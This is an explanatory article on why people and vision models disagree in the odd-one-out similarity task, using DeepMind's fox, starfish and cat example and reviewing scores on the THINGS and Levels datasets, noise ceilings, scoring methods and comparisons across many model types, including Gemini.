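# Why people and vision models disagree about the odd one out

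## How do people and vision models differ when they pick the odd one out?

In the odd-one-out task, a test from cognitive science, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers also run the task on vision models, the computer programs that sort photo libraries, identify flowers and help steer cars. People and models often pick the same picture. When they don't, researchers can use the difference to study how a model groups the things in its pictures.

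In November 2025, Google DeepMind published *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a post on these differences that accompanies a paper in *Nature*. It gives three example triplets, or sets of three images. When shown a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both reliably pick the cake. A triplet of lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle has no clear answer. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat.

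The post describes the lemons triplet once as a case where human judgments vary and once as a case where people and models disagree. The first description matters more, because if people are split, there is no single human answer for a model to match. They may split because lemons and a gazelle are both natural, while lemons and a red telephone booth are both brightly coloured and stay where they are. Splits like this are common. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) collected at least 20 answers to each of 614 randomly chosen triplets, and the most popular answer received 67.3% of them on average. The starfish triplet interests Lampinen and Greff because people mostly agree on it.

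Picking the odd one out of three images means picking the two that are most alike. Most of the models in the post set the cat aside, so for them the photograph of the fox is more like the photograph of the starfish than like the photograph of the cat.

A model that picks the cat as the odd one out from a cat, a fox and a starfish may still be able to name all three animals. Lampinen and Greff give a similar example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but might still miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large vehicles made mostly of metal. The choice also doesn't show whether the model treats the fox and starfish as much more similar than the other two pairs or only slightly more similar, since the answer would be "cat" either way.

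### Vision models and their training

The vision models here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. A computer adjusts a network's internal settings over very many examples until its outputs serve some training goal. The network computes a list of numbers from a photograph, and researchers call this list the representation of the image. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper behind the post, uses a mid-sized network called ViT-B in many of its tests. ViT-B computes 768 numbers per image.

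The numbers can be treated as coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and 768 numbers fix a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where distance still makes sense. After training, two photographs of sheep tend to lie close together in this space, and photographs of a sheep and a cake far apart. Researchers infer the model's choice by computing the representations of the three images, finding the two that are most alike, and counting the remaining image as the odd one out.

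What ends up close to what depends a good deal on the training. Muttenthaler and colleagues used one type of network throughout, because earlier work had found that the type makes no significant difference to agreement with people, while the training images and the training goal make a substantial one. Three kinds of training matter most:

- **Supervised.** The network learns to give each image one label from a fixed list. The standard collection is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The post calls these models image classifiers.
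- **Self-supervised.** The network learns from images alone, without labels. DINOv1 and DINOv2 are examples. Their training pushes the network to compute matching outputs from different crops of the same photograph. Lampinen and Greff's word for models that learn without labels is "unsupervised".
- **Image-text.** The network learns from images that come with text. In CLIP and SigLIP, the training draws the representation of an image towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. CapPa, a relative of these, learns by producing captions.

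Supervised networks are trained on human labels, and image-text networks are trained on human sentences. Self-supervised networks are trained on neither, although people still chose what to photograph.

### What the authors claim

Lampinen and Greff present the starfish triplet as one example of a "systematic misalignment between humans and AI", which they say they observed across many vision models, "from image classifiers to unsupervised models". They write that this happens because most vision models focus more on "superficial features like background color and texture".

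The post gives a model's choice and the reason for it in the same sentence, but the two need different evidence. The choice of the cat is an observation that anyone with the model and the photographs could repeat. The claim that the model chose it because of the background is an explanation, and other explanations would fit the same choice. To support it, someone would have to change the background behind the fox, for example, and see whether the choice changed too.

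The post also doesn't give the number of people or models tested on this triplet, so it is unclear how many "most" refers to. The *Nature* paper doesn't give a count either, and its text doesn't discuss the fox, the starfish and the cat. Its overview figure shows one triplet on which person and model agree and another on which they differ, but the caption mentions only "a human and a neural network model". The figure's photographs come from Pixabay, a stock-photo site, whereas the experiments used photographs from research collections, so the examples probably illustrate the task rather than report a result. Support for the general claim has to come from the large sets of human choices that the paper relies on, the biggest of which contains about 4.7 million.

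The paper does give a related explanation. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, the representations of lizards lie close to those of some plants and fruits, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to similar texture, colour or background. This is arguably a better example than the fox and starfish, which are at least both animals.

### Three animals

Psychologists sort the names of things into levels. A golden retriever is also a dog and an animal. "Dog" is the basic category, the name most people would use first. "Golden retriever" is a narrower, subordinate category, and "animal" is a broader, superordinate one. The scheme goes back to a 1976 paper by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and four colleagues, which Muttenthaler and colleagues cite. In Lampinen and Greff's examples, two golden retrievers share all three levels, a golden retriever and a poodle share the basic and superordinate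 categories, a poodle and an owl share only the superordinate one, and an owl and a truck share none.

On this scheme, the fox, the starfish and the cat belong to three different basic categories but share the superordinate category "animal", so that category can't determine the odd one out. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes the distinction between living and non-living things as extremely salient to people and likely to play a large role in odd-one-out choices, but it can't decide this triplet either, because all three are living things. Zheng and colleagues had pointed out that category membership alone can't explain what people pick when all three objects share a category or when no two of them do.

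People who pick the starfish may be grouping the fox and the cat as mammals, a category broader than "cat" but narrower than "animal". But the fox and the cat also share fur, four legs, a tail, and a face with two eyes and pointed ears, and the starfish has none of these. They also live on land, while the starfish lives in the sea. A person who had never heard of mammals could pick the starfish just by comparing bodies. Since grouping by category and by body shape gives the same answer, this triplet can't show which one people use. A dolphin, a shark and a cow would be a better test, because someone grouping mammals would pick the shark as the odd one out, while someone going by body shape would pick the cow.

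The triplet with the fox and the cat is a slightly awkward example for the paper. In *When AI “thinks” like us*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences describes the models' weakness as one with objects that are related in meaning but look different, and Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate it with dogs and fish, which are both animals but look unlike each other. A fox and a cat are related in meaning, and to most people they look fairly similar as well. If models separate them, the reason can't simply be that models go by appearance and people go by meaning. Models may rely on different parts of appearance, giving more weight to colour, texture and background and less to body shape. Or the photographs may have been unusual, with a cat in an odd pose or against an odd background. One triplet isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

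People do not choose by category alone, and researchers don't ask them to. Muttenthaler and colleagues told participants in their experiment that they could decide by meaning or by visual features, so a person who paired two objects because both were red was following the instructions. Zheng and colleagues worked backwards from human choices to the properties that would account for them. Some of these properties had to do with what kind of thing an object is, some with what it is for, and some with how it looks.

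### Why psychologists use the task

Researchers can also measure similarity by asking people to rate how similar two objects are on a scale from 0 to 10, or to arrange many images on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. People may interpret a rating scale differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. The odd-one-out task needs no scale because people only choose among three images. Zheng and colleagues showed the photographs without names or captions, so people had to judge from the pictures alone.

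The task also helps with a problem in older studies of object concepts, which often asked people to list an object's properties. One large study gathered 2,526 properties for 541 objects this way. But people leave a lot out when they are given an object without any context. Few would mention that a tomato can be thrown, though they know it can. In the task Zheng and colleagues used, the other two objects provide the context. Next to a lipstick and a rock, a tomato might go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

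This takes many choices, because each answer shows only which of three pairs is closest, and the 1,854 kinds of object in Zheng and colleagues' collection make over a billion possible triplets. Their 1.45 million answers covered only about 0.13% of these.

Which two objects people pair can depend on the third. Tomato and milk may go together when the third object is a table, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead. A fixed set of similarities produces both answers if milk is closer to wine than to tomato. Zheng and colleagues built a predictor on that principle, giving each object one fixed list of 49 numbers estimated from the human choices. It matched 63.7% of the answers in their test, not far below the 67.3% that always giving the most popular answer would have matched.

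But people may also give weight to a property only because the neighbouring pictures bring it to mind, as a lipstick might draw attention to the redness of a tomato. Fixed lists can't capture this. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge as one limitation that context doesn't affect the similarity judgments of the models they used. Each photograph goes through the network by itself, so the fox gets the same 768 numbers whether a cat or a birthday cake is next to it.

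## How are a model's choices computed and scored?

Researchers infer a vision model's choice from its representations of the three images, each of which is a list of numbers, or vector. They find the two most similar vectors and take the remaining image as the odd one out. The simplest measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, does the same for each later pair of numbers, and adds up the results. The two vectors with the highest dot product count as the most similar. A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches people's. Guessing would give 33.3%.

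### An example with two numbers per image

In a simple example with invented numbers, a network computes only two values per photograph, one for whether it shows a mammal and one for some surface feature, such as an orange colour. The fox is (1, 1), the cat is (1, 0) and the starfish is (0, 1), so the fox shares the first feature with the cat and the second with the starfish.

We can now give each of the two features a weight and multiply by it before adding up. The similarity of fox and cat is the mammal weight, the similarity of fox and starfish is the surface weight, and the similarity of cat and starfish is 0. The larger weight decides the choice. If the surface weight is larger, the cat is the odd one out, even though the network correctly represents both the cat and the fox as mammals. So a "wrong" choice doesn't show that the network lacks the information behind the human choice.

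In a real network, a feature counts for more when its numbers are larger, and there is no separate list of weights. Multiplying every image's surface number by the square root of 2 has the same effect as a surface weight of 2. The 768 numbers of a ViT-B also don't have labels like "mammal".

To see how close a choice was, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If s(i,j) is the similarity of images i and j, the probability that the third image, k, is the odd one out is

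exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(s(i,j)) + exp(s(i,k)) + exp(s(j,k))]

where exp(s) means the number 2.718 raised to the power s. With a mammal weight of 1 and a surface weight of 2, the cat comes out as the likely odd one out. Swapping the weights swaps the cat and the starfish.

| Odd one out | Closest pair | Probability (mammal 1, surface 2) | Probability (mammal 2, surface 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Fox and starfish | 0.665 | 0.245 |
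| Starfish | Fox and cat | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Fox | Cat and starfish | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Zheng and colleagues used this formula to predict people's choices rather than networks' choices. One person may answer the same triplet differently on different days, and different people may disagree. The predicted probabilities include both kinds of variation, and the study's data can't separate them.

The uncertainty in the three probabilities can be measured by their entropy, which is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. Entropy is 0 when one image has all the probability and 1.10 when each has a third. In the example it is 0.83, so this imaginary network is fairly unsure. In the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the model's entropy with how long people take to answer. Response time is a rough measure of human doubt. People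 took longer on triplets they disagreed about, but the correlations were only between 0.33 and 0.44.

Entropy depends on the overall size of the similarities as well as their order. If both weights in the example were ten times larger, the cat would still be the odd one out, but its probability would rise from 0.665 to more than 0.9999. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying all three similarities by a constant before applying the softmax. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022), an overlapping team, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, tried constants from 1 down to 0.00001 for each network. They looked for the constant that made the probabilities best match how often the network agreed with people, so that choices with a probability of about 0.6 agreed about 60% of the time.

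The weights people use, if they use anything like weights, seem to change with context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) used an older dataset in which participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. In one case, with a deer in the middle, participants' choices paired a dog with a horse-drawn cart and left out a canoe. A model with fixed similarities paired the cart with the canoe, presumably as vehicles, and left out the dog. Born and colleagues then trained a small extra network to compute the weighting from the middle image, and with the deer's weighting the model also left out the canoe. This improved the match with people for all six networks they tried. The ordinary odd-one-out task has no fourth image, and the weighting stays the same for every triplet.

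### Dot product or cosine similarity

The dot product is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, but also when the vectors are long. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1.

The dot product and cosine similarity can give different answers for the same three images. For example, with the invented vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.9, 0.1) and c = (5, 4), the dot products are 0.9 for a and b, 5 for a and c, and 4.9 for b and c. The closest pair is a and c, so b is the odd one out. The cosine similarities are 0.99 for a and b, 0.78 for a and c, and 0.85 for b and c, so the closest pair is a and b, and c is the odd one out. Most people looking at these numbers would probably agree with the cosine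 result, because a and b are almost identical and c is in the closest pair under the dot product only because its vector is long.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared the dot product with cosine similarity and chose cosine similarity because it nearly always gave similar or better agreement with people. The *Nature* preprint uses the dot product for its odd-one-out scores. Later papers use both measures. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses the dot product and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses cosine similarity, both on human choices from THINGS. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses the dot product for vectors estimated from human choices and cosine distance for vectors from networks.

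The dot product is defensible when the vectors are fitted to human choices. Zheng and colleagues wanted their formula to express near-certainty when two objects are so alike that people will pair them whatever the third one is. A dot product can do this because it can grow without limit. Cosine similarities stay between −1 and 1, so without a rescaling constant the softmax never gives any image a probability above 0.79. Zheng and colleagues also tried straight-line distance and got slightly worse predictions. None of this affects which image a network picks, because that depends only on which similarity is highest. For networks, the comparison by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues is the better guide, and it favours the cosine.

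It is hard to say how much this affects published scores. In the preprint, a ViT-B classifier trained on ImageNet scored 34.92% on THINGS, barely above guessing. In the 2022 study, two similar classifiers scored 38.31% and 42.02%. The three networks were also trained differently, so the measure may account for only some of the gap. I would not read much into a difference of three or four points between models from different papers, but all three scores are far below the ceiling set by human disagreement.

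### Which layer the numbers come from

A network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before, and researchers have to choose which layer's output to use. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one number for each label, called a logit, so a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 labels has 1,000 logits. The layer before the last is called the penultimate layer.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues computed both for their ImageNet classifiers and reported whichever score was better. For self-supervised models they used the layer that feeds the "projection head", an extra part added for the training objective. For image-text models they used the shared space where images and texts are compared during training. Earlier layers, which they checked in a few networks, generally agreed less with people.

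The choice between the last two layers affects the scores. In classifiers with the most common training goal, the logits consistently matched people's choices better than the penultimate layer did. With other training goals, the penultimate layer often did better. Reporting the better of the two scores raises the classifiers' results a little, so it can't explain why they fall short of people.

The preprint takes image-text models' numbers from the image encoder and other models' from the penultimate layer. A ViT cuts a photograph into patches and computes a vector for each, plus one for the whole image, called the CLS token. The preprint uses the CLS token. Muttenthaler and colleagues justify their choice of layers by citing earlier findings that these layers match people best. Given the 2022 result on logits, though, their classifiers might have scored somewhat higher with the last layer.

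Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues checked whether low scores reflect the rule used to read a network's choices rather than the network's representation. They built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images. Each triplet had two images from one broad class and one from another, so the labels rather than people determined the right answer. Networks that were better at naming ImageNet photographs also tended to do better on these triplets, with a correlation of 0.70, but the correlation was only 0.10 for the human choices from THINGS. So the rule can detect differences in how well networks separate broad classes, and agreement with people seems to depend on something else as well.

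### The THINGS triplets

Most of the scores in this field come from one set of human choices. THINGS is a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe these kinds as representative of the nouns for objects in American English. The odd-one-out experiment uses only one photograph of each kind, and a computer picked the three objects in each triplet at random.

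The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The collection was still growing when Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper. They had excluded 8.65% of the triplets because workers had answered unusually fast, favoured certain responses regardless of the images, or left answers empty. The 2022 study used 1.46 million choices from 5,301 workers. The full set, which the *Nature* preprint uses, has about 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives the participants' mean age as 37, although 5,170 of them didn't state their age.

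Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 will rarely include two breeds of dog or two kinds of chair, so scores on THINGS mostly reflect how people and models relate objects of quite different kinds. Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but others have no obvious answer, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

Having only one photograph per object limits what THINGS can show about colour and texture. If a model keeps pairing the lizard with plants, the data can't show whether it would do so with any lizard or only with the one on a green background. Researchers can't check by swapping in another photograph, because there are no human choices for the others.

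### Noise ceilings

Nearly all THINGS triplets were answered only once, by one person, and a model gets a point if it picks the same odd one out as that person. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score when people disagree.

For THINGS, the ceiling is the average share of people who gave the most popular answer, which Zheng and colleagues put at 67.3%. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues give it as 67.22%, plus or minus 1.04 points, and the *Nature* preprint gives 66.67%. The differences are within that margin. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

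The estimate is probably slightly too high, because each triplet has only about 25 answers and an image can come out ahead by luck. If 25 people all guessed at random, the most popular answer would get about 43% of the votes on average, instead of a third. The effect is much smaller on triplets where people have a clear favourite.

The ceiling on a model's score is higher than the rate at which two people agree with each other. Suppose that 60% of people pick the first image in a triplet, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model that always picks the first image matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people both pick the first image 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), the second 9% of the time and the third 1% of the time, so they agree 46% of the time. The model scores 14 points higher only because it never picks a minority answer.

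The gap can be even larger when researchers score a model against the majority instead of against individuals, as they do with Levels, a later dataset in which at least five people answered each triplet. They also compute its noise ceiling differently. They hold out one participant, check whether that person's answer matches the majority of the others, and average over all participants and triplets. The ceiling for the broadest kind of triplet is 61.92%, and some of the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had trained on human-like choices scored higher.

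In the 60/30/10 example, with five people per triplet and ties broken at random, a held-out person would match the majority of the other four about 51% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer would match the majority of all five about 75% of the time. So "above the human noise ceiling" on Levels means a model is closer to the typical answer than a single person usually is. That is a good result but not a superhuman one. On THINGS, a model that gives one fixed answer per triplet can't beat the true ceiling except by luck.

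*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which tests language models on words instead of pictures, also treats the majority vote as the human answer when people disagree. For part of their analysis, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues kept only the THINGS triplets for which a statistical model of human choices had correctly predicted the person's answer, which raises the best possible score to 100%. Born and colleagues had only one answer per trial, so they pooled trials whose photographs showed the same classes of object and averaged the share of the most popular answer. This treats two different photographs of a canoe as interchangeable, which is questionable because their backgrounds may affect the answers.

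### Ratings, arrangements and rank correlation

Besides the triplets, researchers use people's similarity ratings from 0 to 10 and their arrangements of images on a screen. They average the ratings for each pair of images. The ratings in the *Nature* preprint come from the psychologist Joshua Peterson and two colleagues, who used six sets of 120 images. One set mixes many kinds of object, and each of the other five covers one category (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture or vegetables).

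In the multi-arrangement task, the distances between images serve as the judgments. One layout gives a value for every pair on the screen, so a few people can cover many pairs. The two datasets in the 2022 study and the preprint had 20 participants each, one with 118 images and the other with 144. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compared networks with an older set of judgments from 16 people on 92 images. The objects in those images were cut out and placed on plain grey, so the original backgrounds could not affect human or machine judgments.

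Ratings and arrangements give a similarity for every pair of images, so researchers compare whole tables of similarities. A set of 118 images has 6,903 pairs. Researchers compute a similarity for each pair from the network's vectors, usually with the cosine or the closely related Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each vector's average from its entries. Then they rank all the pairs from most to least similar, once for the people and once for the network, and use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because only the order counts, it doesn't matter that people's distances are in pixels and the network's similarities run from −1 to 1.

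Suppose people rank fox and cat as the most similar pair, fox and starfish second, and cat and starfish last, while the network swaps the first two. The rank correlation is 0.5, but the network would get the odd-one-out task wrong, because only the top pair counts there. A model's scores on the two kinds of test therefore can't be compared directly, and a rank correlation of 0.5 is not equivalent to an odd-one-out accuracy of 50%. But the pattern across models can be compared, and Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that training mattered more than the type or size of the network on both arrangement datasets, as it did on THINGS.

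## In which kinds of model does the mismatch occur?

In 2022, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues made the first broad comparison, scoring 78 networks on the THINGS triplets. The networks ranged from AlexNet, designed in 2012, to a "gigantic" vision transformer (the same family as ViT-B) trained on about three billion labelled photographs. They included supervised classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models. All had an odd-one-out accuracy below 67.22%, the ceiling set by disagreement among people. The gigantic transformer came closest at 53.94%, about 61% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. A transformer trained on ImageNet scored only 37.03%, about 11% of the way.

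### Size, design and training

The 78 networks differ in many ways at once, so the list alone can't show what raises or lowers a score. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues therefore picked out groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect.

One group consists of copies of ResNet-50, a popular mid-sized network, which other researchers had trained on the same photographs with different training goals. The copies all name 77% to 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. But odd-one-out accuracy was 45.78% for a copy trained with label smoothing, which teaches a network to be slightly unsure of every label, and 52.82% for a copy whose training goal ignored the length of the vectors.

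Another group of models shares a training goal but varies in design, and their scores differ little. NASNet-L, a large network, scored 51.68%, and a version of the much smaller MobileNet-V2 scored 50.67%, although NASNet-L was about six points better at classifying ImageNet photographs. The survey also found no relation between a network's number of parameters and its agreement with people.

The controlled comparison of designs included only convolutional networks, an older family that scans an image with small filters, so it doesn't settle whether transformers would score similarly after the same training. Transformers trained on ImageNet did much worse, with scores such as 37.03% and 42.02%, while AlexNet scored 50.47% despite being far worse than either at naming photographs. The transformers' design may not be the reason, because their training also differed and the best model in the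 survey is a transformer too.

The evidence on training images is clearer. The survey includes two versions of each of four transformers, one trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories and the other on a larger edition with about 21,000. Training on the larger edition raised the scores of the small transformer and the two mid-sized ones by six to seven percentage points, for example from 38.31% to 44.62%.

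Among self-supervised models, the training goal again made a large difference. All seven in the survey are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Jigsaw, which learned to put the shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order, scored 39.56%, and RotNet, which learned to detect how far a photograph is rotated, scored 39.83%. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learned to give similar vectors to two altered versions of one photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs, scored 47.28% and 47.85%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, whose training doesn't use other photographs as negative examples, scored about 42%, even though their vectors are more useful for naming ImageNet photographs than those of SimCLR and MoCo-v2.

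Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues conclude that image-text models, and classifiers trained on larger and more varied datasets, agree with people much better than ImageNet models do. They add that this advantage is inconsistent when they read choices directly from a network's vectors, and becomes clear only after they fit a linear transformation to human choices. Without any fitting, one of the larger CLIP models scored 46.71%, below AlexNet.

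### Triplets on which people agree

The survey used a statistical model of human choices to estimate how certain people would be about each triplet. This separates clear cases from doubtful ones, which a score averaged over all triplets doesn't do. On triplets where people would be very certain, self-supervised models and classifiers trained on either edition of ImageNet chose a different image from people between 10% and 30% of the time. For CLIP and the gigantic transformer, the rate was close to zero.

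Most people agree on the odd one out among the fox, the starfish and the cat. On clear triplets like this one, the mismatch seems to be common in some kinds of model and rare in others. CLIP's middling score also looks better, because most of its disagreements with people must fall on triplets that people themselves find uncertain.

The mismatch also depends on the kind of object. The same statistical model describes each object by 45 properties, such as being an animal or a vehicle, and Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues sorted the triplets by the property that best explains why people paired two of the images. When that property was related to animals, ImageNet models were clearly the worst and image-text models did well. When it was being a vehicle, some ResNets trained on ImageNet were the best and image-text models were among the worst. The best ImageNet model even beat the gigantic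 transformer on a few properties, including those related to tools, paper and liquids. So a ranking of models by overall score doesn't hold for every kind of object, and an example with three animals may make ImageNet classifiers look worse than an example with vehicles would.

### The base models in the *Nature* paper

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested fewer models, but all of them are transformers and most are the same size. The table gives their scores before any adjustment to fit human choices. The last two columns give rank correlations with how people arranged images on a screen, using data collected by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues (118 images) and Marcie King and colleagues (144 images).

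| Base model | What it learned from | THINGS triplets | 118 images | 144 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 39.28% | 0.083 | 0.143 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 34.92% | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 34.84% | 0.041 | 0.095 |
| CapPa ViT-B | Images with captions | 40.58% | 0.373 | 0.301 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Images with text | 43.20% | 0.277 | 0.332 |
| SigLIP So400m | Images with text | 44.24% | 0.226 | 0.267 |
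| DINOv1 ViT-B | ImageNet photographs without labels | 46.75% | 0.312 | 0.286 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | A larger set of photographs without labels | 51.24% | 0.492 | 0.464 |

ViT-B and ViT-L, the two larger classifiers, did barely better than guessing on the triplets, and their similarity scores for the images were almost unrelated to how people arranged them. Unfamiliar images are unlikely to explain this, because the 118 images come from ImageNet, which these classifiers were trained on. DINOv2 did best on all three tests.

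Larger models didn't consistently agree with people more on these tests either. Of the three classifiers, ViT-S, the smallest, agreed with people most on all of them. SigLIP So400m, which is much larger than SigLIP ViT-B, scored a point higher on the triplets but lower on both sets of arrangements. The middle of the ranking also depends on the test. CapPa is behind DINOv1 on the triplets but ahead on the arrangements.

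Neither supervised nor self-supervised models are always closer to people. The most informative pair in the table is ViT-B and DINOv1, which have the same design and learned from the same photographs. ViT-B learned from the labels and DINOv1 didn't, and DINOv1 scored almost 12 points higher on the triplets. In the 2022 survey, however, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels in the standard way scored 50.89%, about three points above the best self-supervised ResNet-50. The two studies used slightly different methods to read choices from the vectors, which may explain part of the conflict, and the networks' training also differed in its details.

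All eight models score well below the ceiling of 66.67%, but two people also agree with each other much less often than that. If the most popular answer to every triplet got 67% of the votes and the other two images split the rest equally, two people would agree about 50% of the time. The actual rate is probably a few points higher, because some triplets are much clearer than others. DINOv2, at 51.24%, therefore matches a person's answer nearly as often as another person would, while ViT-B and ViT-L match it much less often.

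### Models that generate images

Stable Diffusion models produce a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They have to draw cats and starfish convincingly, and they learned from a huge and varied collection of images with text, so one might expect their vectors to reflect human judgments well.

Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*. They added a controlled amount of noise to each THINGS photograph, gave the result to the part of the model that removes noise, and recorded the numbers inside it at several depths. The best layers scored 45.31% for version 1.5, 43.29% for version 2.1 and 45.47% for a faster version called Turbo. These scores are below the average of the networks in the 2022 survey and about level with self-supervised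 models trained on ImageNet alone. Because they come from the best layer of each model, they if anything slightly overstate how well the models agree with people.

Agreement with people also depends on the layer of the model. Linhardt and colleagues found the best agreement in a layer after the middle of the network, where most of the properties behind human choices were also easiest to recover. Colours such as red and green were easier to recover from layers near the input or output. Earlier work on simpler diffusion models had located most of the information about meaning in the narrowest layer, in the middle of the network.

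Agreement held up until noise reached about 30% of the maximum, then fell. When the model also received the text "a photo of a" followed by the object's name, agreement stayed nearly steady at all noise levels, as expected, since the words are almost all the model has to go on when noise is high. But adding text makes the comparison with people less fair, because the people who answered the THINGS triplets saw only the pictures. The scores two paragraphs above come from tests without text.

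According to work that Linhardt and colleagues cite, diffusion models used to name objects rely on shape more than most networks do and make errors similar to people's. Their odd-one-out scores are still mediocre. A model can apparently use shape, and not just colour and texture, to name objects, yet have vectors that group them differently from how people do.

### Training on pictures closer to human experience

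ImageNet has a great many categories for dog breeds, and its categories were never meant to reflect what people see or talk about. Ecoset is a collection of similar size, with 565 categories chosen in the hope that networks trained on them would perceive more as people do. If ImageNet's odd mix of categories causes the mismatch, training on Ecoset should reduce it.

In the 2022 survey, three networks trained on Ecoset agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did. Muttenthaler and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Levels, which has three kinds of triplet. A coarse-grained triplet has images from three different categories, a fine-grained triplet has three images from the same category, and a class-boundary triplet has two images from one category and one from another.

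| Triplets (Ecoset score / ImageNet score) | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 42.83% / 38.41% | 42.65% / 40.18% | 44.98% / 46.46% | 45.86% / 36.08% |
| Fine-grained | 44.39% / 44.31% | 45.16% / 49.95% | 44.80% / 49.98% | 49.59% / 35.76% |
| Class-boundary | 55.47% / 49.81% | 60.34% / 64.58% | 63.85% / 91.90% | 70.38% / 82.28% |

In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, the Ecoset models did better than the ImageNet models in six of twelve comparisons, although the researchers write that the Ecoset models did worse in most settings. On coarse-grained triplets, Ecoset was ahead for three of the four networks, by almost ten points for Inception v3. ImageNet had a clear advantage only on class-boundary triplets, where ResNet-50 scored 28 points higher with ImageNet than with Ecoset.

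That advantage may be weak evidence of human-like perception. The photographs in Levels come from ImageNet, and the class-boundary triplets depend on ImageNet's categories, so a network that learned those categories has been trained on almost exactly this task. For broad comparisons like the fox, starfish and cat, training on Ecoset seems to work somewhat better than training on ImageNet when tested on Levels, but worse on the older datasets. It doesn't come close to removing the mismatch in either case, as the best Ecoset network scored only 45.86% on coarse-grained triplets.

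### Gemini

With language models that accept images, researchers can ask which image is the odd one out instead of comparing the models' vectors. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a prompt that roughly followed the instructions for human participants. They told the model that it would see three images in sequence and asked it to pick the one "least similar to the other two". If it didn't recognise something, it was to go by its best guess. It had to answer "first", "second" or "third" before giving any explanation.

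| Triplets | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 55.0% | 61.3% | 61.92% |
| Fine-grained | 58.8% | 61.3% | 65.92% |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.21% |

On coarse-grained triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than any of the base vision models, the best of which was DINOv2 with 57.38%. On class-boundary triplets, and particularly on coarse-grained ones, both Gemini models did worse than the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had adjusted to human choices. On fine-grained triplets, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than most of the adjusted models. It matched the majority human answer about as often as a single participant did on two of the three kinds of triplet, and was less than five percentage points behind on the third. A model that always gave the typical human answer would score higher,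 so Gemini 2.5 Pro could still improve, but it did far better than ViT-B, whose choices were nearly random.

The reason for the difference is unclear, because Gemini differed from the vision models in both its training and how it was tested. It learned from far more text, which contains a lot of information about which things belong together. It also received all three images and an instruction, so it could consider the other two images when judging each one, and its score is based on its answer rather than on distances between its vectors. Comparing Gemini's internal vectors might show less agreement with people. Both models are also more than a year old, so their scores don't necessarily describe current systems.

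### Do different models make the same choice?

Models with low scores often pick a different image from the one people pick, but they don't necessarily all pick the same one. Two models could both score 45% and still differ from each other as much as from people. Lampinen and Greff make a stronger claim about the fox, the starfish and the cat when they say that most vision models pick the cat.

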